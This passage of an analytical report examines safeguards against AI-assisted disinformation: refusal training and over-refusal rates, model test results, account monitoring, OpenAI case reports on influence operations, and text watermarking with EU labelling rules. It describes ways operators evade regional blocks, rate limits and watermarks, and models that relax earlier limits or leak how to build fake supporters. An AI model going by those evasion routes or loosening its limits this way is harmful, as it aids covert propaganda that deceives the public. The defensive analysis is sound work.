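For harmless requests, the researchers penalised the model for moving away from the frozen original, rather than giving it a correct answer to copy. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, starting from the original model's probabilities. This penalty preserved the model's other behaviour while the harmful examples pushed it towards refusal.

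Training on refusal examples alone caused the severe over-refusal of harmless prompts described earlier. The model's rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests also fell from 26 to 0.1 percent. That improvement means little on its own, because a model that refuses almost everything suspicious will do well on such tests.

In a comparison that used less aggressive training, over-refusal fell from 15 to 5 percent when the researchers replaced harmless answers borrowed from another dataset with the model's own. The matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests had a more local effect. The table shows the effect of adding about 5,000 of the harmless halves to the training of two models. All three columns give the share of requests refused.

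| Model and training | Harmful half of new pairs | Harmless half of new pairs | Other harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without pairs | 91% | 53% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B, with pairs | 88% | 5% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, without pairs | 85% | 82% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with pairs | 81% | 29% | 19% |

Training on the pairs made the models much better at the distinction it was meant to teach and did not make them less cautious in general, although they failed to refuse a few requests they should have refused. The pairs worked much better on one model than on the other, so a developer cannot assume a data mixture that works for one model will work for another.

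The evidence comes from only two small models and one topic. The results have no confidence intervals, and a different random seed could change the over-refusal rate by as much as eight percentage points. WildGuard both selected the training refusals and scored the political results, which could hide its errors.

The definition of harm is a more serious problem. One of the "harmful" requests is for an argument that Pakistan's army should be disbanded, while the harmless request paired with it is a factual question about the country's constitution. Many people would regard the first as ordinary political opinion. The pairs mostly trained the models to distinguish advocacy from information, which is easier than distinguishing honest advocacy from deception. The low rate of over-refusal therefore does not show that a campaigner could still get help with a leaflet. López-Ávila and colleagues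 describe the boundary as a normative choice that has to be made for each deployment.

### What recent models do

Anthropic's published results suggest that training now works very well on single, clearly harmful requests about elections. In the company's April 2026 test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In September, Mythos 5.1 declined 99.7 percent of the harmful requests and none of the legitimate ones.

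Longer conversations are harder. In an April test, a simulated user tried to get help with an influence operation over several turns. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94 percent of the conversations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90 percent. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduced a similar test for elections. Opus 5 later scored 91 percent on it and Mythos 5.1 scored 90 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. These scores do not reflect the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products.

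In September, Anthropic replaced its influence-operations test with a stricter one. The new test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. It includes tasks that look ordinary, such as editing text or organising data, and partial help counts as a failure. Scores from the old and new versions are therefore not comparable.

Anthropic's reviewers also described individual answers. When asked for a novel scene involving a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 discussed the scene but withheld the script of the call, since a real caller could use it. In another test, it helped with the message of a social media campaign but would not plan how to disguise the campaign's accounts as independent people. Both answers are close to following a rule about form. The model did less well when a user repeatedly asked for a list of invented supporters. It kept refusing, but its explanation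 described how to construct one.

### Why a trained rule remains imperfect

No number of training examples can reveal the intent behind a request. Longer conversations may contain more clues, but Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier.

Training also cannot cover events that happen after it ends. The knowledge of Mythos 5.1 ends in June 2026, five months before the American midterms, so a false story from October would have been new to it. Web search can help, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched in 92 and 95 percent, respectively, of tests with questions about the midterms. But a search can also return the false story, and a request to write a post may not prompt a search.

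Anthropic's general test of harmful requests covers only seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. A model may apply a rule less reliably in a language with few training examples. Waight and colleagues suspect that state media and other large institutions have the most influence over models in languages that are rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Speakers of these languages could therefore get both weaker refusals and more slanted answers.

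Helpfulness and caution also compete during training. A reward based on user satisfaction will favour doing what the user asks, even when the user is a propagandist. *SpecEval* recounts a related failure at OpenAI, in which ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made a model more sycophantic. Still, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But a developer who measures only one of these could easily make the other worse.

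Finally, a model may learn to rely on a feature unrelated to harm, such as style or length, if most harmful examples in its training data share it. López-Ávila and colleagues found that controlling the length of their training requests made refusals more reliable, especially for very short requests. The effect of politeness on older models may have had a similar cause. People can also evade trained refusals, and anyone who can retrain a model may be able to remove them, which matters most for open-weight models.

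### What the developer should record

An outsider can judge this work only if the developer keeps records of the training as well as the results. They should include:

- The sources that the developer removed or gave less weight, with the reasons, and a check for known state propaganda in each major language.
- The number of examples that taught the model to refuse, correct, attenuate or fulfil a request, broken down by language, with the instructions for raters and the rate at which they disagreed.
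- The version of the written rule, the starting model, the training method, the source of the rewards and the value of *β* where the method uses one.
- Results from before and after training on new harmful and legitimate requests, including honest advocacy, scored by a judge that did not help to select the training data.
- The date at which the model's knowledge ends, and the failures that the developer knew about at release.

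The developer does not need to publish all of this, since people could misuse a collection of harmful requests, but an independent auditor should be able to see it. Anthropic's recent system cards already give refusal rates for harmful and legitimate requests, usually with margins of error. They cover filtering in a single sentence, which mentions deduplication and classification but not how the company treated state media.

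## Filters, access limits and account monitoring

A trained model's response is based on the current conversation. A request for one short post about electricity prices looks the same whether it comes from an annoyed householder or from an operator who has already created 40 fake householder personas that week. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can add safeguards that use other information, such as the user's earlier requests, payment details and location.

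| Safeguard | Information the model usually lacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on requests | Patterns from recent misuse, which the developer can add without retraining the model | Honest and malicious requests often have the same wording |
| Classifier on answers | The finished text, however the user described the task | Accurate propaganda resembles ordinary writing |
| Regional block | The country the user connects from | Users can disguise it |
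| Identity check | A payment card, phone number or company record | Operators can use front companies; honest users lose anonymity |
| Rate limit | The number of requests per hour or day | A campaign may need only a few |
| Account review | Weeks of requests, links to other accounts, matching posts on public websites | It is slow and intrusive |
| Tips from other companies | Activity on social media and other AI services | It depends on their cooperation |

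Usage terms do not detect misuse, so they are not in the table. Once the developer finds misuse, the terms give it grounds to close the account.

Regional blocks are easy to get around. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, but operators in both countries reached it through VPNs, services that make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. VPN use is at most weak evidence of misuse, since many honest people use VPNs too.

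Payment records can reveal more. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how outside investigators found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which led to a coordinator in the Central African Republic for Politology, a Russian influence network.

Rate limits do little against a patient operator. One campaign that OpenAI found in Argentina aimed for 20 posts a day from each fake account, and a single request can produce a batch of posts.

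### Why most alarms are wrong

Influence operations produce a tiny fraction of a popular service's traffic, so they are hard to isolate even with a good classifier. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, 1,000 of them from influence operations. A classifier that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would flag 900 requests from influence operations and about 100,000 others.

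| Source of the requests | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 1,000 | 900 |
| Everyone else | 99,999,000 | about 100,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is right. In general, let *m* be the malicious share of all requests, *s* the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of honest requests that it flags. The chance that a flagged request is malicious is then

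*p* = *sm* / (*sm* + *f*(1 − *m*))

Because *m* is only 0.00001 here, catching all 1,000 malicious requests would raise *p* only from 0.9 to 1.0 percent. For half the alarms to be right, the developer would have to reduce *f* to about one in 111,000, which means flagging 900 honest requests a day. Teachers, novelists and campaigners probably send more than 900 requests a day that look like propaganda.

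Blocking every flagged request would therefore usually be a mistake. When the harm is nine times the benefit, as in the starting case, refusing makes sense only if *p* is above 10 percent. If *p* is 0.9 percent, the harm would have to be about 111 times the benefit to justify refusing.

The developer could instead pass flagged requests to a slower, more careful classifier. If it kept 90 percent of the correct alarms and only 1 percent of the false ones, 810 correct and 1,000 false alarms would remain, so 45 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Both would probably wrongly flag a novelist's request for help writing a lying politician, for example.

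### Judging accounts instead of messages

Adding up the flags on each account works much better. Suppose the 1,000 malicious requests come from 20 accounts that send 50 each a day, while about 2 million honest accounts also send 50 each. An operator's account will collect about 45 flags a day, and a typical honest account one every 20 days. If the developer reviews only accounts with at least five flags in a day, it will almost certainly find all 20 operators, and it will review any of the honest accounts by chance less than once in 200 days.

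In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts. A fact-checker who handles propaganda all day, for example, will set off the classifier repeatedly. If 200 honest accounts are used for similar work, reviewers will have 220 accounts to examine, of which 20, or 9 percent, will belong to operators. Single-message alarms are correct only a tenth as often, and a small team could review 220 accounts but not 100,000 messages.

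Reviewers can also notice patterns that no single message shows. The same user may write as a student in one request and a pensioner in the next, or the finished text may appear under several names on social media. An operator can respond by spreading the requests over 1,000 accounts. Counting the flags on each account then fails unless the developer can link the accounts through payments, devices or working hours.

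### How OpenAI rates the spread of a campaign

OpenAI's threat reports describe operations the company has found and banned. They use the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, to rate how far each one spread.

| Category | Meaning | OpenAI's ratings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the operation's own audience | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| 2 | Several platforms without wider spread, or wider spread on one platform | "Bogus Bylines" (comments) |
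| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", International Burke Institute |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "Trolling Stone", "No Bell", "Bogus Bylines" (articles) |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None of these cases |

The scale measures how far a story spreads, not how many people believe it. A false story can rise on the scale because a prominent person condemns it, while one that many readers believe without comment may stay low.

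### The February cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers four influence operations whose accounts the company banned. One of them, "Trolling Stone", used ChatGPT to translate articles and write batches of comments about the arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but some of its articles appeared in regional Argentine news outlets, which put the operation at the low end of Category 4.

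The "No Bell" operation used the model for articles and posts that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Many of the articles ran on African news sites under the name of an academic who apparently does not exist. Meta banned the operation's Facebook pages, which had few followers. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from Meta.

"Fish Food" supplied posts for Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, and for accounts with no declared connection to it. One request produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most successful had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The size of the audience therefore probably mattered much more than the text, which fits the sceptics' argument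 that distribution is harder than writing.

In the fourth case, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

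The refusal may have made the campaign slower or worse, but did not stop it. Judging by what OpenAI could find, the campaign failed for other reasons. Most of its posts on X and the art site Pixiv had no engagement, and its YouTube videos had fewer than ten views. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

The user's other reports described a far larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. The reported tactics included false complaints meant to get dissidents' accounts suspended and a fake obituary for a living activist. According to one report, the effort produced over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could match some, but not all, of these claims to public posts.

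### Data centres, tariffs and a think tank

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. In one, "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to create comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, which they posted beside links to genuine news stories. They also used the model to write code for managing social media accounts and to edit work reports. The model refused their requests for personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

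"Tech and Tariffs" used it for comments and cartoons that criticised American trade and technology policy. OpenAI banned both groups and found that most of the posts got little or no engagement. OpenAI's Category 1 rating appears to apply to the second campaign.

A rule against false content would have done little about the data-centre posts, because the campaign "used facts that happen to be true", according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026). The posts deceived readers about who was speaking. A rule against writing for invented members of the public would cover such posts, but the model could apply it only if the request revealed that the speakers were invented.

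The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August promoted the International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank behind the "sovereignty" index. The campaign used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the institute's articles, but not to write the articles themselves. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles and found that the site had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes crediting the wrong author.

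The operators had told the model to hide linguistic signs that they were Russian. This instruction is better evidence of intent than anything in the posts. Most posts had few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI banned the accounts and placed the campaign at the low end of Category 3.

Journalists could check part of this case independently. In *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes the institute insisting that it was a legitimate think tank, but a professor it listed as an expert said she had no association with it.

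### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at English-language media. The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators used a false identity, "Mia Clark", to run a research centre that hired local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Lautman, the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research.

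The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content in most cases. Huo (2026) also emphasises this internal reporting in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

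However, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. A rule about content would have missed most of what these users did with the model, but it might have caught the most damaging part.

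The operators also claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Attention from a politician fits the definition of Category 5, a level not reached by any operation OpenAI had previously disrupted.

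That rating gives little indication of how much ChatGPT contributed. Older campaigns also used staff and false emails and got press coverage, and OpenAI compared the operation to those "of the pre-AI age". It also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

"Bogus Bylines" relied more on the model's writing. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operation's social media comments attracted little attention.

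Bot Mutiny quotes a media forensics specialist from NPR's coverage, who thought that AI had made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. This somewhat supports the prediction that models help most where propagandists write poorly in the target's language, although skilled human editors might have achieved the same. OpenAI banned both groups of accounts and shared information with the authorities.

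### Office work for a covert campaign

Much of the work in these cases would not have broken any rule about what a model may write for the public, because it was for internal use. The users translated instructions to colleagues, formatted spreadsheets, edited budgets and reported to managers. Most of these texts would have been harmless if another company had produced them.

Some users nevertheless made their intent plain. The Chinese status reports openly described covert operations, so a model that followed a rule about stated intent could have declined to edit them. It is less clear that it should have, because better wording in a progress report adds almost nothing to a campaign, while investigators can learn from the report which accounts, hashtags and websites to look for. OpenAI observed in August that even a supporting use of AI can expose a broader operation.

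A provider may therefore do more good by flagging such a request for review than by refusing it. But if it waits to collect evidence, it keeps serving people who may be harassing dissidents. A deadline for deciding on a ban would limit the harm, as would a duty to warn identifiable targets where it is safe.

The cases also favour cooperation between AI providers and social media platforms, because each has information the other lacks. Platforms can see how many people a post reaches and which accounts spread it, while the AI provider can see who requested the text and in what language. They already share tips in fraud cases too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and ended with OpenAI passing signals to other companies and the authorities.

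### What the reports leave out

Each provider can monitor only its own service, but operators use several. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI could make this link only because Anthropic had published a detailed report.

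A ban may also stop an operation only temporarily. OpenAI (2025) described new activity, including promotion of an outlet called Newstop Africa, that matched an operation it had exposed a year earlier. Closing accounts slows such a group and adds to its expenses, but does not remove its staff or clients.

Providers also choose what to disclose. OpenAI devoted its June report to two campaigns that hardly anyone noticed, one against AI data centres and the other connected to accounts that made false claims about OpenAI's security. OpenAI acknowledged that the campaigns did not seem to have shifted opinion, and its evidence may well be sound. But the company has a commercial interest in portraying opposition to data centres as a target of foreign manipulation. Readers could trust the selection more easily if providers disclosed every operation that met fixed criteria.

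Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 operations in two and a half years, or one a month. An increase in that rate could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. OpenAI's reports from February, June and August do not state how many users it banned by mistake, or what share of operations it thinks it misses.

Outside investigators could help estimate the second figure. Suppose they independently found 20 operations that had used a provider's model, and the provider had already detected five of them. Its detection rate would be roughly 25 percent, assuming the 20 were about as hard to detect as the rest. The provider would have to disclose its list of detected operations, at least to an auditor, before learning what the outsiders had found.

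### The cost to privacy

Investigators who review an account see more than the suspected offence. OpenAI mentions in its February report that some workers at Cambodian scam centres asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Few people will object to investigators reading this, but a wrongly suspected fact-checker may have asked ChatGPT about an illness or a divorce. If employees checked every flagged message in the earlier example, they would read about 100,000 innocent messages a day.

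These measures pose the greatest risk to people who criticise their governments. An exile who connects through a VPN, avoids using a real name and writes political posts in two languages looks much like someone running a disinformation campaign. Identity checks would force that person to trust the provider with a name that a government may be looking for. Sharing findings with "the authorities" is also riskier when they belong to a state that runs such campaigns itself.

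EbD-AI does not resolve this conflict between privacy and the protection of public debate, but a developer can reduce it. The developer can use software for the first check, require several flags before a person reads anything, and show reviewers only the flagged conversations until they have grounds to open the rest. After a fixed period, it can delete the records of people it has cleared. Users who lose their accounts should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and the share of successful appeals would give outsiders at least a rough idea of how often the developer bans the wrong people.

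## Labels and watermarks on machine-written text

A developer can monitor an account only while someone is using it. Once an operator copies a post to a social network, readers see the text without the requests that produced it. Transparency, one of EbD-AI's six values, means people should know when they are reading machine-written text. This leads to three measures for text.

| Measure | Who adds it | Whom it should help | How a propagandist avoids it |
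|---|---|---|---|
| Warning inside the answer | The model | The user, who might trust a doubtful claim | Deletes it |
| Visible label on the published text | The publisher or platform | The reader | Leaves it off |
| Watermark that software can read | The developer | Platforms, fact-checkers and researchers | Rewrites the text or uses a model without a watermark |

Like a warning, a label usually depends on the honesty of whoever publishes the text. A platform could add the label instead, but it would first have to know that a machine wrote the text. A watermark could let the platform detect this without the user's cooperation.

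### How a watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple method that later work has often built on. Its first three steps happen at every word the model writes, and the fourth happens when somebody checks a text.

1. The model scores every word in its vocabulary for how well it would fit next.
2. Software combines a secret key with the previous word and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
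3. The software slightly raises the scores of the favoured words, and the model picks its next word using the new scores.
4. A detector with the key reconstructs the split at each word of the text and counts the favoured words.

One kind of watermark splits the model's vocabulary into two parts and makes the model favour words from one of them. After "the hospital is badly", for example, "run" and "managed" might fit equally well, and the model becomes more likely to choose whichever is in the favoured part. The split changes with the previous word, so no word appears suspiciously often.

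A human writer who does not know the key will use favoured words only as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of words checked, *g* is the number of favoured words among them, and *γ* is the favoured share of the vocabulary, so *γT* is the number of favoured words expected by chance. The square root is the standard deviation, or the typical size of random variation around that number. The table assumes that *γ* is 0.5 and the model picks favoured words 65 percent of the time.

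| Length of text | Favoured words | Expected by chance | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 130 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 40 words | 26 | 20 | 1.9 |

If the detector reports a watermark only when *z* is above 4, it wrongly flags about three in 100,000 human-written texts. The longer text passes this threshold, but the 40-word text, about the length of a social media post, does not. A threshold of 1.9 would catch about half of watermarked posts of that length, but it would also flag roughly 2,900 in 100,000 human-written posts.

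Investigators can partly solve this by testing posts together. If 50 suspect accounts each posted a different 40-word comment, the combined 2,000 words would give a *z* of about 13, or about 7 if people had written half the comments. That would be strong evidence that the group contained machine-written text, but would not show which comments the model wrote. The investigators would also need an independent reason to suspect the group.

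Predictable text is harder to watermark because the model has fewer acceptable words to choose from. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". A false notice about a polling date is short and predictable, so watermarks are least useful against one of the most damaging kinds of disinformation.

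### From SynthID-Text to textGrain

Raising the scores of some words slightly distorts the model's writing. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this on average. The model draws several candidates for the next word with their usual probabilities, and a tournament selects one using scores calculated from the key and the preceding words. Averaged over all possible keys, the tournament selects each word as often as the model would have without the watermark. A detector with the key checks whether the words in a text have unusually high scores.

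Google tested the method by marking some of Gemini's answers and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of them with those of unmarked answers. According to Anthropic, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported that the watermark survived small changes to the text but was less reliable after rewriting or translation.

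Even a watermark that leaves word probabilities unchanged on average makes a model's word choice less varied. Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, interviewed Xiang Li, who led the technical report on OpenAI's newer watermark, textGrain. In Li's example, a model is equally likely to describe the weather as warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent. The average across keys is still 50 percent, but with any one key the model favors one word, and a strong watermark can make its answers to a repeated request too similar. OpenAI's method puts a limit on this loss of variety.

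Other developers were slow to follow Google. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found no text watermark at Anthropic and reported that OpenAI had developed one but not released it. OpenAI considered its watermark "trivial" to bypass and worried that it could unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their English, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024). New EU rules then changed both companies' practice. Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026, and OpenAI announced textGrain in October.

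Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, and Fan report the results of OpenAI's watermark tests, in which the target false-positive rate was 1 percent.

| Text in OpenAI's tests | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| 400 tokens, before editing | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced | 66% |
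| The same, with 25% of words replaced | 17% |

Light editing weakens the watermark so much because each word's score depends on the words before it. In the simple method above, replacing a quarter of the words at random leaves only 56 percent of the words both unchanged and preceded by an unchanged word. The *z* of the 200-word text would fall from 4.2 to about 2.4. If the split depended on the previous four words instead of just one, *z* would fall to about 1. A propagandist who has another model rephrase a text will usually change far more than a quarter of the words.

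Newer methods detect unedited text better. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91 to 95 percent for 256-token texts at a target false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. In Mistral's tests, this was better than comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain, but rewriting is still a problem.

Coverage matters as much as accuracy. OpenAI is introducing its watermark by default only in the EU, for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so a Russian or Chinese operator who appears to connect from elsewhere would get unmarked text from ChatGPT. API customers anywhere can choose whether to turn the watermark on. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with the watermark, including older ones, but the watermark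 may be unreliable on six of them when a customer changes certain settings.

### Who can check the mark

Most readers cannot check text for OpenAI's or Anthropic's watermark. OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic offers a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Its examples do not include social media platforms, which see the most suspicious posts and would probably have the most use for a detector.

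Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early version of this kind of watermark in 2022 and has worked at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the EU law passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public, according to Byrne (2026) in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*. However, there is good reason to be cautious about public access, because a propagandist with unlimited use of a detector could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared. Giving platforms and fact-checkers a limited number of checks would reduce this risk while still putting the watermark to use.

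An invisible watermark also falls short of EbD-AI's requirement that nobody should be able to mistake a system's output for a human's, because readers benefit only if somebody checks the text and shows them the result. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, similarly objects that under the EU rules a provider can comply fully while the person who receives the content learns nothing.

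Outsiders cannot easily verify that a developer is using a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by sending many similar requests and looking for a pattern in the answers. A published test of this kind worked on a small model that Desyatirikov had watermarked, but it detected no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

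A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable 5.1 that was absent from two Claude models then listed as unmarked. The result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable had refused 44 percent of the requests, and some versions of them more often than others. When Anthropic later added watermarks to the other two models, one of them showed a similar pattern. This favours Anthropic's account, but an unmarked model from another company also produced a pattern of about the same size. An auditor would need the key or access to the detector to settle the matter.

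### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, for example with a watermark, so that software can recognise it as artificial. It also requires organisations that use AI to write text informing the public about matters of public interest to disclose this when they publish it, for example with a visible label.

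Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers four more months to mark the output of systems already on the market. That period ended on 2 December, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), and providers that do not comply now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

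Both duties have exceptions that matter for text. A provider does not have to mark output if its system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. A publisher does not have to label text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) also describes the labelling duty as covering content that nobody has reviewed.

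The second exception is reasonable for a newspaper whose staff check an AI draft, since the newspaper is already answerable for what it prints. But it would probably also have covered the articles that the Iranian "Bogus Bylines" operation placed with genuine editors, who took responsibility for publishing them. A covert outlet could also appoint an editor and claim the exception. Many operators would not bother to claim it, because they already hide their identities and are unlikely to obey a labelling law.

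The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version of a voluntary code on 10 June. The code is separate from the one for general-purpose models and has one part for providers and another for organisations that use their systems. It had about 190 signatories by August, according to Anthropic.

Critics complained that watermarks would make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that only very short texts would suffer and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The threshold seems a sensible technical compromise, but many of the comments and posts in influence operations are shorter.

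Each developer's detector recognises only that developer's watermark, so a fact-checker currently has to try several detectors. Signatories to the code must introduce a way for detectors to work together by 2 February 2027, according to compliancehub.wiki. This could help the code more than making detectors more accurate would, because a fact-checker rarely knows which model an operator used.

### How readers respond to labels

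Labeling a text as AI-generated might make readers less likely to believe it, but does not always make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The labels did not significantly affect how much the message changed participants' views.

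*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a nationally representative sample of British adults judged a text less accurate when it carried an AI label, though the label had few wider effects. These results are compatible because a reader can doubt some of an argument's facts and still move towards its conclusion. The label's effect did not differ significantly between one-sided and balanced texts, so readers apparently did not use it to distinguish advocacy from fair explanation.

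Labels can also affect how readers judge unlabelled text, though the evidence here comes from images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels reduced belief in false claims shown with AI-made images. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled images. If the same happens with text, a labelling law that only honest publishers obey could make unlabelled propaganda more credible.

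Honest publishers also have a reason to avoid labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A charity that labels its leaflet may therefore lose support to a rival that uses the exception for human review to leave its own unlabelled.

The wording of a label matters too. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research comparing labels about AI origin with labels about potential harm. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the harm labels discouraged sharing more. A platform can't apply a harm label based on a watermark alone, because someone first has to establish that the post is misleading.

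### Machine-written and deceptive are different things

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who writes an announcement and asks Claude to tidy or translate it may end up with a watermarked document. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. The watermark will therefore appear on an exile's truthful account of an arrest if Claude translated it, but not on lies that a propagandist wrote without AI.

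A missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote the text, since the operator may have rewritten it or used an open-weight model that adds no watermark. Finding the same watermark in posts from several accounts would not show that one operator runs them, because millions of people use the same models and neither OpenAI's detector nor Anthropic's watermark identifies the user. Li told Fan that a watermark can serve as a lead in tracing a text but cannot establish how much of it a machine wrote.

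Some covert campaigns would deceive readers even if their text were accurately labeled. Readers who saw "AI-generated" beside one of the "Data Center Bandwagon" comments about electricity bills could still have believed that a real American householder had used ChatGPT to write it.

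## Testing whether the safeguards hold

After training a model and adding filters, a developer has to find out whether people can still get disinformation from it. The usual test is to send the model a set of harmful requests and report the compliance rate, the share that it fulfils. The test's designer must choose which claims to use, which requests to make, what counts as fulfilling a request, who or what judges the responses, and which harmless requests to include for comparison. Any of these choices can change a model's score by more than the gap between two competing models.

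### How to build a test

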